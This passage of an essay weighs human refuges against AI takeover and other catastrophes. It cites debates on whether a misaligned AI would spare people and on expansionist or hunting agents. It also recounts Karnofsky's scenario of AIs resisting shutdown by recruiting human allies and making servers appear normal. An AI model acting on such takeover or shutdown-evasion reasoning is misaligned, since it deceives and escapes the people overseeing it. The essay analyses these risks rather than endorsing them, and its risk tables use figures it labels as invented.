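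Soares replies that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as making it care properly. He thinks an AI is moderately likely to care about something rather like humans, but he expects such an AI to build an improved substitute instead of keeping the original humans.

*What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, a LessWrong discussion from 2024, gives more arguments on both sides. AIs that learn from human writing may pick up a human degree of kindness, and humans create nature reserves. But humans also put far more resources into eating animals than into protecting them. And if many AIs compete, those that devote no resources to people may outgrow the others, so slight concern for people could disappear after many generations of AIs building other AIs.

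An agent spares people if k − h is greater than c, where k is the value it puts on their survival, h is the value it puts on harming or using them, and c is the value it gives up elsewhere by sparing them. Retreat can bring c close to zero, and then a very small k can be enough to save people. But if h is even slightly larger than k, the agent won't spare them, however small c is. Christiano likewise says that when sparing people requires giving up so little, tiny preferences in either direction decide the outcome.

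Commenters raise the problem that an AI might be willing to pay only a dollar for someone's survival when a protected habitat costs much more. A self-sufficient refuge solves this problem because people who already have a habitat need only ask the AI not to take it.

Christiano thinks people are more likely to die from a war between AIs, a takeover by an AI too weak to safely leave people alone, or an AI whose preferences rule out human survival. An AI of the last kind might want to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. People living elsewhere might survive that, or a war over the Earth's resources.

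A refuge is also less likely to be left alone when more AIs can reach it, because every one of them has to tolerate it. If ten agents decide independently and each has a 95% chance of tolerating the refuge, the chance that all ten do is about 60%. With fifty agents it is about 8%. An agent that actively protected the refuge would improve these odds.

In the same discussion as Christiano, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt very roughly estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two in three chance that, if it did, it would kill everyone. On those figures, about one takeover in six would kill nearly everyone but leave survivors, and a refuge could matter a great deal in such cases. Greenblatt later lowered the 50% estimate to about 20%.

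### People as possible makers of a rival

Soares's other reason for an AI to kill people is that they might build a rival superintelligence. He argues that killing them is easier than making everything robust against whatever they build next or monitoring people who are trying to evade surveillance.

A small population gives a refuge only limited protection. A hundred people could not make advanced microchips, but they might have brought computers, and a trained AI model fits on a few hard drives. An archive of human knowledge would make a refuge look more dangerous if it included AI research.

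Carl Shulman, who argued in a 2010 paper that an unsure AI has reason to cooperate, thinks policing people would take few resources, because several superintelligent guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of serious trouble from humans.

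If those limits are roughly right, and trouble from people would lose the agent everything it has, the remaining risk matters more than the resources spent on guards. A one in a billion chance of losing everything is as bad as losing a billionth of it, which is a thousand times what the guards use. The agent would have to value people at about that billionth to keep them alive. If the worst they could do is wreck a few machines, the remaining risk hardly matters.

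The agent's motive to prevent rivals is probably strongest soon after a takeover, when it has few resources and people still have data centres. Later it may have grown so much that no newcomer could catch up. People might therefore do best to hide at first, but hiding can also make the agent less likely to tolerate them. It can easily watch a village it knows about, whereas a hidden group it has only heard of might be building anything. The agent may find it simpler to kill such a group than to keep looking for it.

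### Whether giving up technology would help

Some forum writers think that people who are not trying to build an AI have little to fear. They argue that the only real threat to an advanced AI is another one, and that a god would not bother to kill ants. Others reply that humans kill many ants, some because they have become a nuisance and some because they live where we want to pour cement. On this view, harmless people are safe only if they are valuable to the agent or if killing them would take more resources than they use.

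An agent that wants materials will build on a good site whether or not the people there are dangerous, so the ants under the cement are the better comparison for it. An agent that fears a rival loses its main reason to attack people if they give up computers. These two agents call for opposite kinds of refuge. A sealed habitat on Mars could survive the ruin of the Earth's climate, but it needs computers and automation to keep its air clean. A village of farmers without computers can live only on the Earth and would die if its crops failed.

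The villagers would also have to convince the agent that they had given up AI. It could check their power use from outside, because nearly all the energy a refuge uses leaves it as heat. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, which is large but no longer exceptional, takes very roughly 50 gigawatt-hours on chips from the mid-2020s. A village with 20 kilowatts to spare would need almost 300 years to supply that much energy. But running a small trained model can take less than a kilowatt, so low power use would not show that the village had no AI. Better methods could also reduce the energy that training needs.

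The agent could go further and put sensors in every room. A very capable one could probably verify almost anything about the present, but it could not know what the residents' grandchildren would decide, so the inspections would never end. The residents would have no way to inspect the agent, so they could not tell whether it meant to keep its side of the bargain. They also could not punish it for breaking its word.

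Soares thinks it unlikely that humanity would survive confined to the solar system with its technology permanently restricted. Shulman thinks an agent willing to spare people could avoid imposing even those restrictions with little loss to itself. If Shulman is right, giving up technology matters mainly while the agent is still weak enough to be threatened by what people might build.

### Messages to a future AI

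Turchin has tried to influence the agent's choice directly. His *Message to Any Future AI* (2017) is an open letter for AIs to read early in their development. The 2021 version is mainly for unfriendly AIs, since a benevolent one may not need it. According to the abstract, he wants to persuade even a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that cares only about making paperclips, to use a very small part of its resources to preserve human lives.

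proto.life's *5 ways to save humanity from a malicious AI* (2021) describes some of his arguments. One is that cooperating with humans will improve the AI's chances of achieving any goal it may have. Another is that the AI cannot be certain it is outside a simulation in which humans are testing its benevolence. Yudkowsky had listed a simulated world as a reason why superintelligence might never arise. Turchin uses the same possibility to give a superintelligence a reason to behave well.

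A comment on Yudkowsky's 2024 essay weighs what an AI would give up by sparing people against what it might lose by not sparing them. The AI might one day meet aliens, the owners of a simulation or some other powerful judge. Let m be the chance of such a meeting, j the chance that the judge cares how the AI treated its creators, and V what the AI stands to lose. Sparing people is worthwhile if m × j × V is greater than what the AI gives up to do so. If V is everything the AI has and it gives up the Earth's sunlight, m and j need to be only about one in 47,000 each. For the town of 1,000, one in four billion each would be enough.

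The main weakness of the argument is that probabilities this small can justify almost anything. A judge might just as well reward the AI for wiping out a dangerous species, and nobody knows how to compare the two possibilities. An AI might also discount the letter because humans would make this plea whether or not it was sound. Even if the arguments are good, a superintelligence would probably think of them without help.

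One reader of a similar letter from 2023, *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, feared that an AI that accepted such arguments might keep people alive without giving them lives worth living. A counter-appeal with the same main title concedes that an AI has some valid reasons to keep some humans, but nowhere near as many as are alive now. If an agent only needs to show a judge that its creators survived, a refuge of a thousand people on Mars may be enough, and their survival would then remove one of the agent's reasons for sparing everyone else.

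### Property rights in space

Another proposal is to assign property rights in space before AIs surpass people, so that they develop within a legal system that already recognises human property. Current law provides little basis for this. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory on the Moon or other bodies, and lawyers disagree about how far it lets anyone own what they dig up there.

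People would not have to keep much for themselves. If 8 billion people each owned an equal share of the Sun's output, each share would be about 48,000 terawatts, more than 2,000 times humanity's present power use. An owner who needed 20 kilowatts could keep less than a trillionth of their share and let AIs use the rest.

Whether AIs would respect such rights is one of the main disputes in the comments on *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*. One commenter argues that AIs, unlike animals, can talk to us and make contracts, and will arise within existing systems of law. War usually costs more than trade, and some countries with almost no armed forces are not invaded. It seems plausible that AIs that used the same laws among themselves would hesitate to undermine them.

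In reply, commenters ask who would enforce the contracts. Once AIs produce everything and humans only collect an income, the AIs could gain by agreeing on a new system that leaves humans out, and superintelligences should be able to coordinate that much. Another commenter expects that if dogs had property rights, people would soon cheat them out of everything they owned. The commenter suggests paying humans a regular income, so that no single bad bargain could ruin them permanently.

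A legal title would probably help most when the threat is economic displacement and courts still work and answer to people. A refuge could make its title impossible to sell, so that nobody could persuade the residents to give it up. It should perhaps also keep its claim small. If humans owned half the solar system, AIs would have a strong reason to overturn the law, but hardly any agent would bother to do so for one asteroid with few resources. But people with a small claim would have little to offer in trade.

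### What people give up in return

A small group on a site with few resources, with its own air and power and no means of building an AI, is about the easiest part of humanity for an agent to spare. It takes almost nothing that the agent wants and is unlikely to produce a rival. But for the same reasons, it has very little to bargain with or defend itself with. Its safety depends on the agent continuing to spare it, and the agent may acquire new goals, build successors that do not share its old ones, or find a use for the site.

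## Which threats a refuge could outlast, and what it might cost

A refuge's value depends on what its people would have to survive. The mildest case is a disaster that AI helped to cause but nobody directs. An AI might also take over the Earth without expanding beyond it, or several AIs might go to war with one another. An agent that spreads through space and uses whatever it finds would be even harder to survive, as would one determined to find everyone.

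### A disaster that nobody directs

Somebody might use an AI to design a virus, or faulty automated warnings might help start a nuclear war. Once the virus is spreading or the missiles have landed, the AI plays no further part, and nothing is looking for survivors. Hanson and Jebari planned for this sort of disaster, so their advice about stocked mines and permanent residents applies. The crew of Turchin and Green's converted submarine could wait out an epidemic for several years if they were already at sea when it began.

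Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns to him than AI doom. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that RAND researchers thought an AI could cause human extinction, but that this would be extremely difficult. They thought nuclear war was unlikely to cause extinction and that pandemics were a bigger threat.

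If killing everyone is that hard, people in a refuge would rarely be the only survivors, which was also Beckstead's conclusion.

### When the AIs are no cleverer than people

An AI able to take over the Earth might not find it easy to locate a few people in hiding. Holden Karnofsky argues in an essay on Cold Takes that AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity through sheer numbers, although he isn't writing about refuges. If every AI capable of a takeover could easily find people in hiding, refuges would be useful against undirected disasters and almost nothing else.

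He imagines that around 2036 somebody builds an AI that can do anything a person working remotely can do. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so by the estimates he uses, the computers that trained it could run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one, so there might soon be billions of them.

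If people tried to switch off the servers, Karnofsky expects the AIs would get round this by recruiting human allies to rent property for them, or by making a company's servers appear to be working normally. He compares the situation to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. He assumes that the AIs want to do this and that they cooperate, so he considers only whether they could win, not how likely they are to try.

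If he is right, an AI takeover could happen with something close to today's technology. The victors would have no fleet of spacecraft, and at least at first they would have as much trouble finding a quiet submarine as navies do now. This is why the middle cases matter, since they include agents strong enough to take the cities but too weak to search everywhere.

The AIs would probably not stay that weak. If 300 million AIs doubled in number every year, they would outnumber people within five years, about when Turchin and Green's submarine would run out of food. Many of them could be doing research on sensors, and a refuge would then survive only if the AIs did not care about it.

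An AI that cared only about Earth would leave a Mars colony alone, but Garrett's point about timing suggests that no self-sufficient colony would exist yet. On Earth, people might survive for a long time in places the AI had no use for. They would have little chance of rebuilding, because the AI would still hold the land they needed.

### AIs at war with one another

Karnofsky considers the objection that if many companies and governments have AIs, a balance of power will stop any one of them from taking over. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs have different goals from people and coordinate against them. If they don't coordinate, they may fight each other instead.

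People in a refuge would be bystanders in such a war, and each side would have more urgent targets than a hundred people in a mine. But one side might seize the refuge to keep its reactor or computers from the other, or destroy it if it suspected an enemy outpost. The safest refuge would have little worth capturing and be far from anything either side was likely to attack.

A refuge could face weapons worse than nuclear ones. In *Brightening the Skies*, the planetary scientist Crawford (2022) agrees with other writers that someone could steer an asteroid into the Earth and cause an extinction-level catastrophe. A colony elsewhere in the solar system would protect people from such an impact better than a bunker on Earth, though people in submarines might also survive.

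A war between AIs is in one way more hopeful than a takeover by a single AI, because a war can end. If the AIs destroy each other's factories and power stations, people could come out into a ruined world with no AI agents left in it. If one side wins, the survivors have to live with the winner, which will have had a lot of practice at finding hidden enemies.

### An agent that keeps expanding, and one that hunts

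The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, gives a reason to expect lasting agents to be those that spread. He compares an AI that cares only about making paperclips with one that cares only about making spaceships. If they start with equal resources and come into conflict, the spaceship maker should win easily and fill space with its own kind. He offers this as reassurance that absurd goals will die out, but it shouldn't reassure people in a refuge, because the agent that reached them would be one that had beaten its rivals at expanding.

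Such an agent would probably start with the material that is easiest to collect. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, lists how much mass each part of the solar system holds and how much energy it takes to lift a kilogram of it into space:

| Place | Mass (kg) | Energy to lift 1 kg (megajoules) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid belt | 2 × 10²¹ | Almost none |
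| Moon | 7 × 10²² | 3 |
| Mars | 6 × 10²³ | 13 |
| Earth | 6 × 10²⁴ | 63 |
| Oort cloud (icy bodies far beyond the planets) | 2 × 10²⁵ | Almost none |

On these figures, a hollowed-out asteroid is a poor place to hide because a miner would go there early. The Earth's gravity partly protects it, but only from an agent that is short of energy. An agent that captured the Sun's whole output would have enough energy in under two weeks to lift all of the planet's material into space.

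The Oort cloud is the best place on the list. It holds more material than the Earth, but that material is scattered through an enormous volume that begins about 2,000 times as far from the Sun as we are. Harry points out that the travel needed to collect it would cancel the energy saved by the weak gravity there. People would also need more than 550 years to get there at the speed of Voyager 1, one of the fastest probes so far.

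An agent like this would probably reach every refuge eventually, unless it chose to leave some matter unused. The people in a refuge also could not rebuild on any scale, because they would need the same matter and energy as the agent.

An agent that pursues people is a worse threat, because living in a place it has no other use for wouldn't protect them. Hiding in a submarine or on a cold comet might delay discovery for years, and a ship that left early and travelled at very nearly the speed of light might stay ahead. Otherwise people could only hope that the pursuer broke down or changed its mind.

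### What a refuge is worth

The value of a refuge in any one of these cases is

P × S × R,

where P is the chance that the case happens and leaves nobody outside the refuge able to rebuild, S is the chance that the refuge survives it, and R is the chance that its people can then rebuild. If the danger never ends, surviving can mean lasting a century. Adding up the results for all five cases gives the total chance that the refuge saves civilisation.

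The numbers in this illustration are invented:

| Case | P | S | R | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandemic or war that nobody directs | 1% | 50% | 50% | 0.25% |
| AI takes the Earth and stops there | 3% | 20% | 5% | 0.03% |
| AIs at war with one another | 2% | 10% | 10% | 0.02% |
| Agent that keeps expanding | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.001% |
| Pursuer | 2% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.00002% |
| Total | 13% | | | 0.30% |

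Here an AI with its own aims accounts for 12 of the 13 percentage points of risk. The undirected disaster accounts for only one point of risk but 83% of the refuge's value. Someone who builds a refuge mainly out of worry about hostile AI could therefore find it most useful against pandemics. A takeover of the Earth would contribute as much value as the undirected disaster only if the chance of rebuilding afterwards were 42% instead of 5%.

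The result depends on whether success requires rebuilding civilisation. If survival alone is enough, R drops out of the formula and the total rises to 1.4%. The takeover accounts for 43% of that total and the undirected disaster for 36%. Someone who would be satisfied with a few hundred people living quietly for a century has a much better reason to prepare for AI than someone who wants civilisation to recover.

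These two people would also build different refuges. A refuge from a pandemic needs supplies for a few years, and navies already run vessels that come close to meeting that need. A refuge from an AI that controls the Earth has to make its own spare parts for as long as the AI lasts. It seems sensible to build the cheaper kind first, since it would also offer some protection against a weak or short-lived AI.

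### Money and talent

*Space Colonization and Why Humanity is Better Off Not Pursuing It*, an essay on a University of Southern California website, argues that a self-sufficient colony would take a large amount of resources that could be used to solve problems on Earth. It also argues that the early phases of colonisation would do little to reduce the danger.

The figures in the illustration support this. Of the 13 percentage points of risk, the refuge rescues civilisation in 0.30, or about 2.3% of the cases where something goes wrong. A prevention programme that cut every risk by 2.3% would do as much for the survival of civilisation, and it would also save billions of people who would never get into a refuge.

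One reply is that the money would not otherwise go to prevention. Ćirković cites a 2014 comparison in which obesity costs the United States about 12 times as much each year as its national space programme. He also notes that some refuge technology could be used to settle the solar system. People might pay for that technology anyway. Refuges are also unlikely to draw much talent away from AI safety, because someone who designs submarine air filters probably wouldn't otherwise work on it.

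A refuge as cheap as a converted submarine, at about $1 billion, could be worth having even if it takes a little from other projects. A Mars city is much harder to justify on safety grounds, since it would compete with them for rockets, engineers and political attention for decades before it could save anybody.

### Leaders who have somewhere to go

People often take more risks when they expect to escape the consequences. Economists call this moral hazard, and it could make a refuge harmful even if nobody ever used it.

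Fortune (2025), drawing on excerpts from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told his team in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing AGI. He thought the scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would badly want the technology. He said going in would be optional.

The remark shows that Sutskever, who was helping to build the technology, was thinking about protection for its builders and not for everyone else. It doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI took more risk because of a bunker, and Sutskever left the company months later.

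Suppose, for example, that the head of a company will release an AI as long as his own chance of dying from it is at most 2%. If he believes a bunker would save him half the time, he will accept a 4% chance of catastrophe, which doubles the danger for people without a bunker. In the earlier illustration, a much smaller increase would cancel the refuge's whole benefit. Building it would only have to lead people to raise all the risks by 2.4%.

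The best reply is that a well-informed leader should take little comfort in a bunker, because it would probably fail against the AI he is about to release. The danger comes from leaders who overrate their bunkers. A government could also keep the people who make decisions about AI out of the refuge. Jebari's plan to draft residents at random would nearly do this, since the head of an AI company would be no more likely than anyone else to get a place.

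### Places for the rich

In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse* (2022), the American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes meeting five very rich men in the desert, at least two of them billionaires. They had invited him to talk about the future of technology but wanted to know where to hide. One had nearly finished a system of underground bunkers and asked how he could keep control of his guards after money became worthless.

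The men considered keeping the combinations to the food stores secret, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, or building robots to replace the guards. Rushkoff suggested treating the guards as friends now, and the men rolled their eyes. He thinks such people want to earn enough money to protect themselves from the damage they do by earning it.

Rushkoff reports that a Texas company already sells an 8-by-12-foot shelter for $40,000 and one with a pool and a bowling lane for $8.3 million. Giving everyone on Earth one of the small shelters would cost about $320 trillion, nearly three times what the world produces in a year. Any real refuge will therefore leave out almost everybody, and the argument is about who gets in.

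If a refuge is meant to carry on the species, selling places in it isn't necessarily wrong, because the money might pay for a refuge that would not otherwise exist. But wealth is a poor guide to who would be useful in a sealed community, which needs people who can grow food, set bones and repair pumps. Rushkoff doubts that luxury bunkers would work, since one contaminated growing room could ruin the food supply and nobody could bring in fresh soil.

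Rushkoff found one alternative in a plan by JC Cole, a former president of the American Chamber of Commerce in Latvia, to build self-sufficient farms near New York. An investor would pay $3 million for a guarded place to shelter and a share in a network of local farms, which would give the neighbours their own food supply. Cole told Rushkoff that he worried less about armed gangs than about a woman at the gate with a baby, asking for food. Nobody had invested when Rushkoff wrote about the plan.

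Cole's farms would do nothing to stop an advanced agent, but they could help a region through a failed harvest or a broken supply chain. They would also be useful to outsiders before any catastrophe, which makes them easier to justify than a private bunker.

### A refuge that builds its own AI

The billionaires' idea of robot guards raises another objection, that people who have escaped one dangerous AI may build another to look after them. More refuges mean more chances for this to happen. If each of 20 colonies has an independent 2% chance of building a dangerous AI in a century, the chance that at least one does is 33%. That AI could then threaten the other 19, creating the kind of common-cause failure that the separate colonies were meant to avoid.

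Crawford lists poorly regulated AI among the problems that countries can't solve separately. He would like a world government limited to matters that national and local governments can't handle, and he thinks its institutions could later extend to other planets. In the near term he suggests a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency. Inspectors from such a body could look for forbidden AI research on Mars as they would on Earth.

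This works much better for an open settlement than for a secret one. If a refuge is hidden so well that an advanced agent can't find it, human inspectors won't find it either. But one more small group adds little to the danger while large companies on Earth are building more powerful AI every year. The objection becomes serious if AI development stops on Earth but continues in the refuge.

### Whether scattered colonies would become enemies

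Even without AI, people in distant colonies might threaten each other. The philosopher Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, made this argument in the journal *Futures* in 2018 and summarised it for Nautilus. People on different worlds would evolve apart, and would speed this up by redesigning their own bodies and brains. Their languages, religions and governments would also diverge. Eventually some might doubt that the others were conscious.

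Groups this different would find it hard to trust each other. If one built defences, its neighbour might mistake them for preparations to attack, and arm itself in response. Scholars of international relations call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even between groups that both want peace.

A government with police and courts can prevent much of this violence on Earth, but Torres thinks no government could do the same across interstellar distances. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, which is far too slow for a police force. Threatening to retaliate might not work either, because the victim may not know which of billions of possible attackers to punish. Philosophical Disquisitions (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that "every second of delayed colonization" is immensely desirable.

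Torres drew on the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark skies* came out in 2020. Deudney denies that colonies are necessary for surviving disasters on the Earth and argues that they bring severe dangers. According to Crawford's account of the book, these include fights over resources, wars between colonies and the Earth, asteroids used as weapons, and the rise of totalitarian governments. Deudney supports using space for science, for monitoring arms agreements and for protecting the Earth from asteroids, but he objects to large numbers of people living there. He thinks that if humanity can't overcome its divisions on the Earth, where conditions are easier, it is even less likely to do so in space.

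Crawford answers that humanity has to solve this problem on Earth anyway to survive, and that a solution here would help in space. He also thinks seeing Earth from space could give people a stronger sense of belonging together. Bayesian Investor, a self-described adversary of Deudney, complains in the review *Dark Skies* (2023) that Deudney's book gives little support for the claim that his policies would turn out better.

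In his 2019 reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that beings who no longer evolve by natural selection would leave behind the aggression it produced. This is optimistic, because an agent that never evolved can still have reasons to remove a threat. His point about diversity is stronger. People who redesign themselves will become very different from one another on Earth too, where enemies can reach each other much more easily than across light-years. In *The nutshell kings* (2022), he adds that people already have weapons that could destroy their habitat, and that this threat will remain as long as they have only one planet.

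He also thinks the defenders of a planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage. An invading fleet would have to bring its supplies across interstellar space. The defenders could destroy whatever it had come to take, and the invaders would find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. This is a good argument against wars for plunder, but a weaker reply to Torres, whose attackers strike first because they are afraid. They want the other side gone, so they wouldn't mind if it destroyed its own resources.

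Ćirković makes an exception for cases of "huge technological imbalance". He thinks such an imbalance is very unlikely between two human factions, but people would face one if one colony had built an advanced agent and the others had not.

In a July 2026 paper, Harry is also pessimistic, although he writes about settlers around other stars and does not discuss AI. He expects the settlers to lose touch with their home system and drift away from its ideas and technology. Even if they forgot where they came from, they could find it again, and after a few million years their better-armed descendants might return and wipe out the people who had stayed. The danger grows with time and with the number of separate groups. Spreading out protects against a supernova or a passing star, but Harry says that astronomers could predict such events, whereas nobody can predict what a civilisation will become.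 He concludes that fragmentation is a greater risk than these astronomical events, and that a civilisation that has to leave should move as a whole.

This does not follow from predictability alone, since an unpredictable danger can still be small. Harry doesn't estimate how likely such a war would be. A war between two colonies might not kill anyone on the others. Ten colonies make 45 pairs that could fight, while two make only one, so wars may well be more common with ten. But humanity goes extinct only if the fighting reaches all ten. Torres suggests a weapon that could reach them all, a particle accelerator that sets off vacuum collapse. Ćirković replies that nobody knows whether the vacuum is unstable.

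Signals cross the settled part of the solar system in minutes or hours, which Ćirković considers a trivial delay, so a common government for the Earth, the Moon and Mars is at least possible. Torres's argument is much stronger for colonies around other stars, where the delay would stop people from keeping the peace among themselves. Those colonies also have the best chance of outlasting an agent on the Earth, because the same delay would stop it from controlling its distant copies.
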